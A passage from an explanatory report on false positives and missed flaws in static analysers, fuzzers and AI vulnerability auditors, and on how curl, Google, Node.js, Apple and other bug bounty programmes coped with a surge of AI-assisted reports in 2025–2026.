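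If the program instead builds the command from the value under key B, an attacker can run commands on the server. An analyser that keeps a single taint mark for the whole table gives the same result for both versions, so it either raises a false alarm on the original or misses the command injection in the new one. An analyser that tracked each key separately would get both right, but programs often compute a key while running, and then the analyser has to approximate again. Tracking more detail also takes more time, and companies with millions of lines of code often give up precision for speed.

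Xiong and Zhang ran four analysers on all 2,740 cases in the benchmark:

| Tool | Vulnerable cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 56.3% |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 51.9% |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 54.7% |

SonarQube missed 4% of the vulnerable cases and Joern missed 92%, but both were barely better than chance at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Each flagged vulnerable cases only one percentage point more often than safe ones. The two tools differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm, and adjusting that reduces missed vulnerabilities only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. CodeQL flagged vulnerable cases 29 points more often than safe ones, which reflects better analysis, and better analysis can reduce both errors at once. The test may be unfair to SonarQube, since it counted any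 vulnerability alert in a file, whatever its type.

Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, reports a false positive rate of 3.2%, based on user feedback on more than 137 million issues in 2025. That is the share of reviewed findings that users called false, while 94.6% is the share of safe cases that the tool flagged. Many of the benchmark's safe cases, like the HashMap program, also closely resemble vulnerable ones, and such cases are presumably much rarer in customers' code.

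Counting only the flaws that several analysers reported would not have removed most of the false alarms. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710 safe cases, more than half of the 1,325 in the benchmark. Only 14 false alarms came from CodeQL alone and 11 from Semgrep alone. Tools that approximate in similar ways make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a flaw is real.

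### How much noise developers tolerated

Coverity, which began selling a static analyser in 2002, chose not to over-approximate. Its engineers let the tool skip code that was hard to analyse, because they wanted to find many real bugs with few false reports and did not need to find every bug. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, their 2010 account, draws on experience with about 700 customers. When more than 30% of reports were false, people could easily start to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false reports. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. The first reports mattered most, because a user who met about three false ones at the start tended to dismiss the tool.

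Users also often labelled a report false because they did not understand it. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C language allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. For many years Coverity gave up on checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. It could find these errors easily enough but could not explain them to many of its users, so it accepted missing them to avoid reports that users would consider false.

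Those misses attracted little attention. For more than nine months, a fault in an early research version of the tool made it ignore most uses of arrays. Customers did care if the tool missed a bug they had planted as a test, or one that had hurt them the week before. They were also annoyed when the tool stopped reporting bugs they had already seen after an upgrade.

Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought static analysis tools were worth using. Fourteen complained about the output, including false positives and too many warnings. Nineteen said the tools did not explain results well enough to show what the problem was or what to do about it. Some thought false positives would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better. The sample was small and 16 of the developers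 worked at one company, but Coverity, which sold a static analysis tool, had reported the same problem.

Google tried three times to introduce FindBugs, an analyser for Java, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the failures. The first attempt was a dashboard of nightly results, which developers rarely looked at. Then, in one week of May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Finally, Google posted the warnings as comments on code under review, but developers lost confidence because of unhelpful comments, and Google dropped the system in 2011.

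The 10% limit on unwanted warnings comes from its successor, Tricorder. Developers can click "Not useful" or "Please fix" on a warning. The Tricorder team switches off an analyser if its ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%, and keeps it off until its author improves it. Checks that stop code from compiling must produce no unwanted warnings. One check was right every time, but about once a week someone complained that it was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the check's message.

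Google puts Tricorder's overall rate of unwanted warnings at just below 5%, which it achieved partly by keeping the analysis simple. Almost all of the analysers look at one function at a time, so they can't trace the flow of tainted data between functions that many security flaws depend on.

A 10% limit on false positives requires a finding to have a 90% chance of being real, which is much stricter than the 0.75% reporting threshold calculated earlier for a flaw worth 20,000 dollars. At the same checking costs, a 90% threshold would make sense only if fixing the flaw were worth about 117 dollars. That value is plausible for the ordinary bugs that most of these tools look for, but far too low for a serious vulnerability. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, noticed that some groups of developers had come to accept high false positive rates, at least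 in some domains. The threshold calculation predicts this tolerance wherever missing a bug is expensive.

### Where CodeQL's false alarms come from

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, examined why a modern analyser still raises many false alarms. They ran CodeQL's security queries on 167 Java program versions with known vulnerabilities, drawn from 110 projects. The ten noisiest queries raised 19,456 alerts that did not match the known vulnerability. One query, which looks for user input written to log files, produced 60% of these. The researchers sampled 50 false positives from each of the ten queries and read the code behind all 500.

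| Why the alarm was false | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code had already made the value safe | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a dataset named in a web request, but first checks the name against a register |
| Attackers cannot reach the code | 29.4% | A database command in Apache Tika belongs to an offline evaluation tool |
| Only trusted people can supply or see the value | 27.6% | A file operation in Apache Kylin requires administrator rights |
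| The code does release a lock that CodeQL thought it might not | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a clean-up step that always runs |
| The destination is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes the data to an internal stream, not to a web page |

In the second and third rows, which make up 57% of the sample, the alarms were false because of where the code runs or who can use it. CodeQL may have tracked the data correctly. In the Kylin case, a value from a web request does influence which file the program writes. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on whether the project promises protection against its own administrators, and tracking the data more precisely wouldn't settle that. A reviewer with a stricter view of security might have called some of these alarms real.

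Sajadi and colleagues then rewrote the queries to recognise the patterns they had found. For example, one new rule drops an alert about a lock if a clean-up block releases the same lock. The refined queries removed 409 of the 500 false positives (82%) but only 16% of the reported paths and locations in the wider dataset. Many of the rules listed particular functions that the researchers had already reviewed, so these rules had little effect on other projects. The refinements also removed seven of the 56 correctly reported paths to known vulnerabilities. Some of these were in code that a rule had excluded as tests or examples.

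AI may reduce the work of fitting the rules to each project. The researchers gave two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 50 new false alarms each and asked them to refine the query. Each succeeded 28% of the time on its own. With the researchers' rules as templates, Codex succeeded 56% of the time and Claude Code 62%. A developer can inspect a refined query and reuse it on every later scan, whereas an AI filter has to judge each new alarm separately.

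Despite their many alerts, the ten original queries found only seven of the 81 known vulnerabilities they should have covered, a miss rate of 91%. They raised nearly 2,800 unmatched alerts for each known vulnerability they found. At ten minutes an alert, the low end of the range at Tencent, checking them would take more than 460 hours per vulnerability. The researchers read only a sample of the unmatched alerts, so some may be real flaws that nobody has recorded. CodeQL's 97% recall on the OWASP Benchmark came from small, artificial programs, so it is a poor guide to how much the tool finds in real ones.

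### How fuzzing errs

A fuzzer starts with some sample inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new code as starting points for further changes. A developer usually has to write a harness, a small piece of code that passes the generated inputs to the part of the program under test. Many memory errors cause no visible harm, so testers also build the program with a sanitizer, a checker that stops the program when it makes an error such as reading past the end of a buffer.

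A crash or a sanitizer report is evidence in itself, because it comes with an input that anyone can run again. False alarms are therefore few. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, describe several ways in which fuzzers miss flaws:

- **The inputs never reach the faulty code.** A program may reject any file with a wrong checksum, and random changes almost never produce a right one. Testers often have to remove such checks before fuzzing.
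- **The faulty code runs, but nothing triggers the flaw.** In the database program SQLite3, fuzzers reached many known bugs without meeting the specific conditions that set them off.
- **The flaw does not cause a crash.** A program that leaks information or lets the wrong person log in can carry on running normally. A fuzzer detects this only if somebody has written a special test for it.
- **The test machine is the wrong kind.** One flaw in the PHP language appears only on 32-bit systems, so no amount of fuzzing on a 64-bit system will trigger it.

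Fuzzing also has no clear stopping point, and the computing time needed to find each further bug rises steeply. When a fuzzer has found nothing for a week, the program may have no bugs left, or it may still have bugs that the fuzzer can't reach.

Fuzzing still produces some noise, because one bug can cause crashes on many inputs and someone has to work out which crashes share a cause. Developers can fix one crash, then run the program again on the other inputs to see which still fail. They can't sort false static-analysis alarms this way, because there is no real bug to fix.

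A faulty harness can also cause crashes. If a library must load its settings before it reads a file and the harness skips that step, the library may crash on valid files, although no properly written program would use it that way. Other crashes come from real bugs but need an input that no attacker can supply, such as a damaged settings file that only the administrator can edit. Maintainers may therefore judge a crash to be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability.

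### What each method missed

Hassler and colleagues compared 13 fuzzers with five static analysers on seven open-source C and C++ programs. The programs contained 112 known bugs that the makers of the Magma benchmark had put back. Each fuzzer ran ten times on each program, for 48 hours each time. A bug counted as found if the fuzzer triggered it at least once.

| Method | Found, of 112 | Missed |
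|---|---|---|
| Best fuzzer (AFL++) | 37 | 67% |
| All 13 fuzzers | 43 | 62% |
| Best static analyser (CodeQL), automatic scoring | 31 | 72% |
| All five static analysers, automatic scoring | 40 | 64% |
| All five static analysers, checked by hand | 12 | 89% |
| All 18 tools, automatic scoring | 73 | 35% |

Automatic scoring credited a static analyser with finding a bug if it reported a similar type of flaw in the right function. By this measure, static analysis and fuzzing performed about equally well but found mostly different bugs. Both methods found only ten of the same bugs, and combining them cut the share missed to 35%. The five static analysers produced more than 44,000 reports. But when two researchers read the 424 reports in the relevant functions, only 35 described the known bug well enough for a code reviewer to identify it, and these covered 12 bugs.

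In the hand-checked results, the 18 tools together found between 43 and 55 bugs and missed between 51% and 62%, depending on how many of the 12 the fuzzers had also found. The benchmark probably overstates how well the fuzzers perform, since it came with harnesses and recorded every triggered bug, including any that a real sanitizer might have missed.

Adding static analysis to fuzzing was still worth considering. Running 12 more fuzzers alongside AFL++ added only six bugs, because fuzzers tend to find the same ones. The static analysers may have added up to 12, although someone would have had to pick them out of the 44,000 reports. Static analysers also use much less computing power. Hassler and colleagues put the electricity at about 0.4 cents per bug for CodeQL and 58.5 cents for AFL++, using the generous automatic scoring. For CodeQL, paying people to read the reports would cost far more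 than the electricity.

The evidence on AI auditors is less clear. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code with three language models, including GPT-4.1. The models matched and sometimes beat the analysers on recall, but keeping false alarms down still required fixed rules. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared open-source models with Bandit, an analyser for Python, and found that the models raised many false alarms and had very low accuracy. One of those models, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. Neither comparison is a good guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

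*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find the flaws reported by Snyk Code, the security company Snyk's static analyser. The agents' recall varied with the type of flaw, and they also reported many things that Snyk Code had not. Snyk describes these extra reports as a mix of false positives, general review comments and likely gaps in its own product. It concludes that AI agents and static analysis catch different flaws and work best together. This is plausible, and Coverity's engineers had long known that one tool's finds rarely include all of another's. But because the benchmark counts only flaws that Snyk Code reported, Snyk Code has perfect recall by definition, and the results can't show how many flaws both methods missed.

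### Which lessons carry over to AI auditors

Developers will probably react to false alarms from AI auditors as they did to those from earlier tools, because someone who gets several false reports in a row has little reason to care what kind of tool produced them. The limits of 10% and 20% apply less readily to AI auditors, because companies set them for tools that mostly report ordinary bugs. An AI auditor looking for serious flaws in exposed software can justify more false alarms if somebody has time to check them.

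AI auditors can avoid some of the errors that static analysers make. A model can read the HashMap program as a person would and detect that it never uses the attacker's value. It can also detect that a file belongs to a test suite or that a function requires administrator rights. Facts like these accounted for more than half of the CodeQL false alarms in the sample. Coverity left out complicated concurrency errors, but a model can include them because it can explain them and answer questions about them. However, it can't take into account how customers have set up the software if nobody has written that down, and a fluent explanation can make a false finding take longer to reject.

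AI auditors lack the repeatability of static analysis. A team that corrects a CodeQL query can rely on the correction in every later scan. Coverity banned randomness from its tool and tried to keep changes in the reported bugs below 5% per release, because users expected the same results each time. An AI auditor may report different flaws on each run, so a finding can disappear even though nobody has fixed the flaw. Fuzzing is random too, but a developer can rerun a saved crashing input to see whether the bug is still there. A developer can do the same with an AI auditor's finding when it comes with a working proof of concept.

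It is also harder to tell what an AI auditor has left unchecked. Coverity's engineers had a law, "No Check = No Bug", meaning that a tool finds no bugs in code it can't examine and no violations of properties it doesn't test. Users of a static analyser can at least list the rules that ran, and users of a fuzzer can see which lines of code its inputs reached. An AI auditor's logs may show which files it opened, but it could have opened a file without considering every kind of flaw the file might contain.

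## What happened when AI-written reports reached bug bounties?

A company that runs a static analyser on its own code has to read the false alarms itself, whereas in a bug bounty the project's staff or volunteers read whatever outsiders send, and they normally charge nothing for invalid reports. Sophos notes that even before AI, a fairly low share of reports were valid. But a convincing report used to take hours of skilled work, which limited how many came in.

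### Why cheap reports go unchecked

Suppose a reporter has a possible flaw with probability *p* of being real. Checking it would cost the reporter *c*, and writing the report costs *w*. A reporter who checks first pays *c* every time but saves *w* whenever the flaw turns out to be false. If the check is reliable and the project pays the same reward either way, checking first is worthwhile only when

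(1 − *p*)*w* > *c*.

If a possible flaw has a 10% chance of being real and the report takes $100 worth of work to write, the reporter saves money by checking first as long as the check costs less than $90. If a model writes the report for $1, the check has to cost less than 90 cents. The size of the bounty doesn't change these limits, so a larger bounty makes less likely flaws worth sending but doesn't give reporters any more reason to check them.

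A penalty gives reporters a reason to check their reports. If a reporter loses *D* for an invalid report, through a forfeited deposit or a damaged reputation, checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)(*w* + *D*) > *c*. With a 25-dollar penalty and a one-dollar report, checks costing up to about 23 dollars become worthwhile.

Curl paid about $1,150 for each of its 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. When 15% of reports were valid, the average report earned about $170. At 5%, it still earned about $57, far more than the cost of generating one with a model. The drop in valid reports therefore did little to discourage people from sending more.

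### How curl's bounty failed

Between the bounty's launch in April 2019 and about the end of 2023, curl received 415 reports. The maintainers confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities (15%) and classed another 77 as informative, which usually meant they were plain bugs. The other 66% were neither. Stenberg recounts this history on the blog where *The pressure* appears. He compared the worthless reports of those years to crude spam because they were so quick to recognise.

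A report from December 2023 took longer to assess. It described a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and its author had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the code three times without finding the overflow, then asked where it was. The answers contained more invented details and looked like a language model's work, though Stenberg could not be certain. He closed the report that afternoon.

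In 2025 curl received more than twice as many reports as in previous years, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%. Maintainers had to read about seven reports to find one vulnerability at the 15% rate, and twenty at 5%. If each report took 1.5 to 12 person-hours, as Stenberg's account of that year implies, the time needed to find one vulnerability rose from 10–80 person-hours to 30–240.

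Stenberg blamed AI only in part. Earlier researchers might already have found the easy flaws, and more reporters seemed determined to argue that a finding was critical than to help fix it. Stenberg also suspected that bounty money attracted bad reports. But Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid bounties, and HackerOne's figures showed that they had received about the same number of reports as before, or slightly fewer. Money therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Stenberg left open why curl suffered more than the others.

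The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The maintainers moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and continued to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent AI-generated junk.

### What curl risked to reduce the load

The number of reports dropped sharply in February. On 1 March the maintainers returned to HackerOne because GitHub's system emailed the full text of each confidential report and gave them no way to publish the invalid ones. They still offered no rewards. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities.

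The better reports brought more work. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by late spring curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each report takes as long to assess as before, assessing one a day takes between 10 and 84 hours a week. Each real vulnerability also needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on these reports, and all the main maintainers later said they were overloaded.

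They responded with further restrictions, each of which made it likelier that a real flaw would go unreported or stay open longer:

| Step in 2026 | What it saved | What it risked |
|---|---|---|
| End of rewards, 31 January | Reports sent only for money | Researchers who need the income may search elsewhere or sell what they find |
| No reports accepted in July | A month of assessment | A real flaw could wait 31 days before anyone looked at it |
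| LOW and MEDIUM flaws reported in public, from 26 October | Some of the maintainers' share of the work | Attackers can read about a flaw before users have a release that fixes it |

The HIGH-severity flaw reported to curl in September illustrates how the July pause could have delayed an important fix. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours on 15 September and released a fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. If Luna Tong of Anthropic, who found the flaw, had been ready to report it on 1 July, the pause would have roughly doubled users' wait. Tong used the same OSS Scanner that later sent curl 45 lesser findings, so a project that refused all AI-assisted reports would have rejected the report of one of curl's most serious flaws in years.

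Before the pause, the maintainers learned that the CVE Program's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg replied that the organisation above curl in the programme could issue any CVE numbers needed in an emergency. In the end, none were needed. No company bought a support contract to keep access to the maintainers during July, which Stenberg took to mean that commercial users were not worried. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because they may not have known about a flaw that affected them.

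The October rule is based on severity. The maintainers could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions as less than HIGH, and Stenberg accepted that attackers would have "a slightly longer window" to exploit those flaws. Most users get the fix only with the next release, which can be several weeks away. A reporter could also publish a HIGH flaw by mistake. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem, and the evidence on inflated severity ratings supports that view.

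Handling reports publicly lets more people share the work, though each report still takes as much work as before. It may also prevent some missed vulnerabilities. When curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers now run AI models on the fixes to look for similar mistakes nearby. If a fix is public before the release, they can do this while there is still time to correct what they find. The maintainers also considered dismissing all vulnerabilities rated LOW, but decided against it because reporters could appeal through the CVE Program and somebody else would then assign the CVE number.

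### Why did invented reports vanish at curl but not at Google?

Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme on 1 October 2026. The programme, launched in 2022, covers software such as the Go language and the Angular web framework. Google said automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It will still consider some product vulnerability reports through its Cloud programme, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

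Google had tried a milder remedy in March by asking for "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes this statement but presents it as a refusal of AI-generated reports. Six months later, Google evidently still had more invalid reports than it could handle.

Stenberg says on the blog where *curl on OSS-Scanner* appears that invented reports have been practically gone from curl since spring 2026, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. This is consistent with Google's account, because Google counts all invalid reports, which can include accurate reports of bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. About 85% of curl's reports in 2026 were not confirmed as vulnerabilities, so Google's description would fit them too.

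Invalid reports to curl became more likely to describe real bugs. In 2026 about 43% of reports described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, compared with 19% in the bounty's first years. The share describing neither a vulnerability nor a bug fell from 66% to about 41%. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was about the same in both periods, so that figure alone would not have shown any improvement.

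Some of the difference between the two programmes is probably real, and money is the most obvious cause. Google's bounty programmes paid out 17 million dollars in 2025, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, while curl pays nothing. When curl returned to HackerOne without rewards, the junk reports did not come back, which suggests that the money had attracted them more than the platform. The comparison is imperfect because AI models were improving during the same weeks. Stenberg says they now often produce a good reproducer after "a prompt or two", so a reporter can check a finding with much less effort than before.

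Google's reporters could use the same improved models, so better models alone would not explain why Google still had so many invalid reports in October. The type of reporter may matter more. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, quoted in *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, describes three groups behind the poor submissions: amateurs looking for their first bug, established researchers misled by their AI agents, and experienced developers whose systems scan code and submit reports automatically. Developers running automated systems have little reason to target a project that doesn't pay, but researchers who want credit for finding a curl vulnerability still have a reason to report one.

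Public exposure is a less convincing explanation. Curl publishes invalid reports along with valid ones, so anyone can see who sent a bad one. But it was already doing this in 2025, when the invented reports were at their worst. Many of the people who sent them used pseudonyms and may not have cared about being exposed.

### Node.js, the Linux kernel and the Internet Bug Bounty

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, avoided the surge of reports that hit curl during most of 2025. Then it received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. All were invalid, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project. The maintainers then required a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a researcher's past reports. The policy, announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), initially let newcomers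 send a limited number of reports. An update on 19 February stopped newcomers without a score from reporting through HackerOne and told them to contact the security team on Slack instead.

The requirement did not keep the number of reports down. A later update from the OpenJS Foundation (2026) lists 352 reports over two years, or about 15 a month, with 65 in March 2026 alone. The reports had also changed, much as they had at curl. Most still fell outside the project's threat model, the document that defines what it promises to protect, but they described bugs worth fixing. Many were duplicates.

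In February the project's security lead proposed handling all reports in public, keeping only rare cases secret. The reason, much the same as Bachmeyer's, was that AI findings were "effectively public already". Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, took the same position in May, saying that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". He added that a private list worsens the kernel's problem with duplicate reports, because reporters can't see what others have sent.

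Curl decides whether to keep a report private by how serious the flaw is, while Torvalds's rule depends on how the flaw was found. Applied literally, Torvalds's rule would make even a very dangerous flaw public if AI had found it, and would give reporters who want secrecy a reason to hide their use of AI. Curl's rule avoids both problems, though somebody has to judge the severity before the report is public. The case for Torvalds's rule is strongest for flaws that many people are finding at once, and weaker for a subtle flaw that only one research team has found, through an expensive search.

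The Internet Bug Bounty, a donated fund that paid for curl's rewards for many years, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. It explained that the programme exists to get flaws fixed as well as found, and that it needed to reconsider its incentives (quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Node.js had relied on the fund since 2016 and had no budget of its own, so it stopped paying too (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). Honest researchers there lost their rewards regardless of the quality of their reports.

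The commercial platforms saw similar growth. Reports to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false, according to National Technology's *Bug bounty programmes strained by ‘never ending’ AI reports*. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* puts HackerOne's total for March at 46,947 reports, up 76% from a year earlier, with about a quarter valid and exploitable. If those second-hand figures are right, HackerOne received nearly 12,000 valid reports that month, and rejecting all the additional reports to avoid false alarms would have meant missing many real flaws.

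### Did Apple lose a serious flaw among junk reports?

In August 2026 several news sites described a case in which a defence against false alarms had apparently caused Apple to miss a dangerous flaw. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, reported that Apple's submission limits had blocked a report of a flaw in Screen Sharing, the Mac's remote-control feature. The flaw could give an attacker full control of a Mac and had an estimated black-market value of 100,000 to 200,000 dollars. TechRadar (2026) went further and claimed in its headline that *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*.

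Since June, Apple has capped the number of reports each researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the cap must wait 30 days or ask for a higher limit, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Bynario, a seven-person Italian company, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws in three weeks. TechSpot reports that the quota initially blocked the company when it tried to submit five of them. The cap kept the Screen Sharing report from being filed, so it was never lost among low-quality reports at Apple.

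Ticong (2026) explains in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple contacted Bynario and investigated the flaw, and that Apple's advisory credits the company's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and two other researchers. The timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* shows that Apple received the report before 27 July and released the fix that day, a week before Leong's article appeared.

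The cap delayed a valid report, but the length of the delay is unclear from these accounts. 9to5Mac attributes Apple's contact with Bynario to the Financial Times' reporting on the case, and a researcher whose case drew no press attention might have waited the full 30 days. But Apple also credited two other people with finding the same flaw, so it might have learned of it even if Bynario had remained blocked.

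The danger was also more limited than "full control of a Mac" suggests, because an attacker needed the password for an old remote-access option that the Mac's owner had to have switched on. On 6 August Apple issued an emergency fix for a separate Screen Sharing flaw that let an attacker sign in without a password, and again credited Pesoli. The finder of a third flaw in the same feature never reported it to Apple, but Calif does not connect that with the cap.

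### Which honest reporters do the remedies shut out?

Ending payment discourages people who send reports for money, but it gives the remaining reporters no new reason to check their findings. It also drives away skilled researchers who live on bounties. Curl seems to have managed without them. It confirmed about 13 vulnerabilities a year while it paid, and in 2026 it was on course to publish 30 CVEs by mid-year. Better tools probably account for much of that increase, so it doesn't show what paid researchers would have added. Ending payment is riskier for companies whose flaws fetch high prices on the black market, because researchers can sell their findings there instead.

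The threat of a ban gives reporters a reason to check their findings. Apple can stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, including unvalidated AI findings, and may permanently remove anyone with more than two such suspensions. Reporters who find real defects but mistake them for vulnerabilities are most at risk of an unfair ban. At curl, 43% of reports describe such defects, and even the maintainers often find the distinction difficult. Public ridicule probably also deters beginners who are unsure of a finding.

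Apple will still process a suspended researcher's report if it includes a captured Target Flag or a complete demonstration in a virtual copy of the operating system. Target Flags are markers that Apple places in protected parts of its systems, and capturing one shows that the researcher got past the protection. This exception limits how many vulnerabilities Apple misses because of suspensions. Some could still be missed, because finding a flaw takes less skill than producing such a demonstration, and Target Flags do not cover every category of research.

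**Reputation limits** shut out newcomers. Stenberg says most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported to the project before. Some may have a record elsewhere, but an engineer who finds a flaw at work may never have used a bounty platform. A good record also doesn't guarantee a valid report, as the invented WebSocket report showed. Node.js reduces the damage by offering newcomers another way to make contact, though some will not make the effort for an unpaid report.

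A cap on open reports falls hardest on the most productive researchers. A company with 50 real findings reaches the limit as quickly as an amateur with 50 invented ones. Apple lets researchers request a higher limit, and GitHub has begun to base researchers' initial access to its bounty on their track record. Both approaches are better than a fixed limit, but a researcher who reaches the cap has to persuade someone that a finding is urgent before anyone has read the report.

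**Deposits** fit the problem best in theory. Stenberg objected to the trouble of handling the money and said that a fee would stop some people with real findings. It would most affect people with little money or no way to pay online. Deposits also work badly without rewards to offset the loss. At curl's 2026 rates, a 25-dollar deposit returned only for confirmed vulnerabilities would cost the average reporter about 21 dollars per report. Returning it for plain bugs as well would cut the loss to about 10 dollars.

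**Required reproducers** make the reporter do more of the checking. Stenberg asks for them because a maintainer who doesn't get one has to write it to confirm the flaw and test the fix. The requirement shuts out people who can see a flaw in the code but can't trigger it, perhaps because it needs unusual hardware or rare timing. Node.js now requires reproducers to be in JavaScript, which makes reporting harder for researchers who work in other languages. AI has made both obstacles much smaller, so this remedy now probably excludes fewer honest reporters than any of the others. But a working reproducer doesn't establish that the behaviour is a vulnerability, and most of the invalid reports that curl and Node.js now receive are invalid because it isn't one.

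Some projects would rather have a patch than a report. Google now directs researchers to a separate programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Curl can run proposed code changes through about 200 automated checks before a person looks at them, which it can't do with a written vulnerability report. Paying for patches would also address the Internet Bug Bounty's complaint that finding flaws had outpaced fixing them. But it excludes people who can find a flaw but don't know the software well enough to fix it, unless the project also accepts rough attempts. Stenberg, for example, would gladly take a patch that is 80% right.

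**AI sorting** reduces the work of answering reports that took little effort to produce. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer who receives 20 to 40 reports a week describes working through them with an AI agent. The maintainer repeatedly challenges each of the agent's conclusions until it either explains at length why the report is invalid or, more rarely, shows that the flaw is real. The maintainer accepted too many weak reports in the past and now prefers to push back too hard, which raises the risk of dismissing a real vulnerability.

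The same maintainer gives a report much more attention after realising that a human wrote it. This is understandable, but it puts some honest reporters at a disadvantage. People who are not fluent in English often use AI to translate or polish their reports, as Stenberg pointed out early in the flood, and maintainers may be more sceptical of a real flaw when the description is machine-written. Now that almost every report involves AI, writing style is very weak evidence of whether a flaw is real.

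## How often are AI auditors right, and who decides?

A bounty report's quality depends on the person who sends it as well as the model that helped write it. Anthropic's open-source scanning programme shows more directly what the models can do, because Anthropic makes the models, runs the scans, hires outside firms to check many of the findings and publishes the totals. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported that 94.2% of the findings those firms had reviewed were real. Three days later it sent curl 45 findings, and the maintainers confirmed five of them (11.1%) as vulnerabilities.

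### What the 94% measures

The programme uses Mythos and other models in Anthropic's Claude family. A "candidate" is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Other candidates go straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

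| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude produced candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported after review | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported without review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The 94.2% rate (6,009 of 6,376) includes duplicates and flaws that the project is unlikely to fix. Anthropic includes them because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report, when nobody knows what the project will want to fix. That is a fair reason, but the rate then measures how often the problem exists, while a maintainer wants to know how often there is something to act on. Anthropic adds that the firms can make mistakes, and considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

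The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and not a random 17%, because Anthropic prioritizes findings rated high or critical. Severe findings might be more reliable than average, since a serious memory error often produces an unmistakable crash, or less reliable, since more has to be true for a flaw to be severe. Between 16% and 99% of all the candidates could be real, depending on how many of the unreviewed ones are. Reviewing 400 candidates picked at random would narrow that range to about ten percentage points.

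The rate also doesn't describe most of what maintainers received. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, 63% had not gone through the outside review, and Anthropic labels this group as possibly containing false positives. Another 4,147 findings that the firms had confirmed were still unreported. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says that many real bugs are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

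The backlog of unreported candidate vulnerabilities is growing. In June, Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers in roughly 60 days, and estimated that reporting the whole list would take about 2.4 years at that pace. By November, Anthropic had reported about 3,500 more findings, but Claude had produced about 14,900 more candidates. While a flaw waits on that list, users of the affected software are as exposed as if no one had found it.

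### Curl's verdict on the same kind of finding

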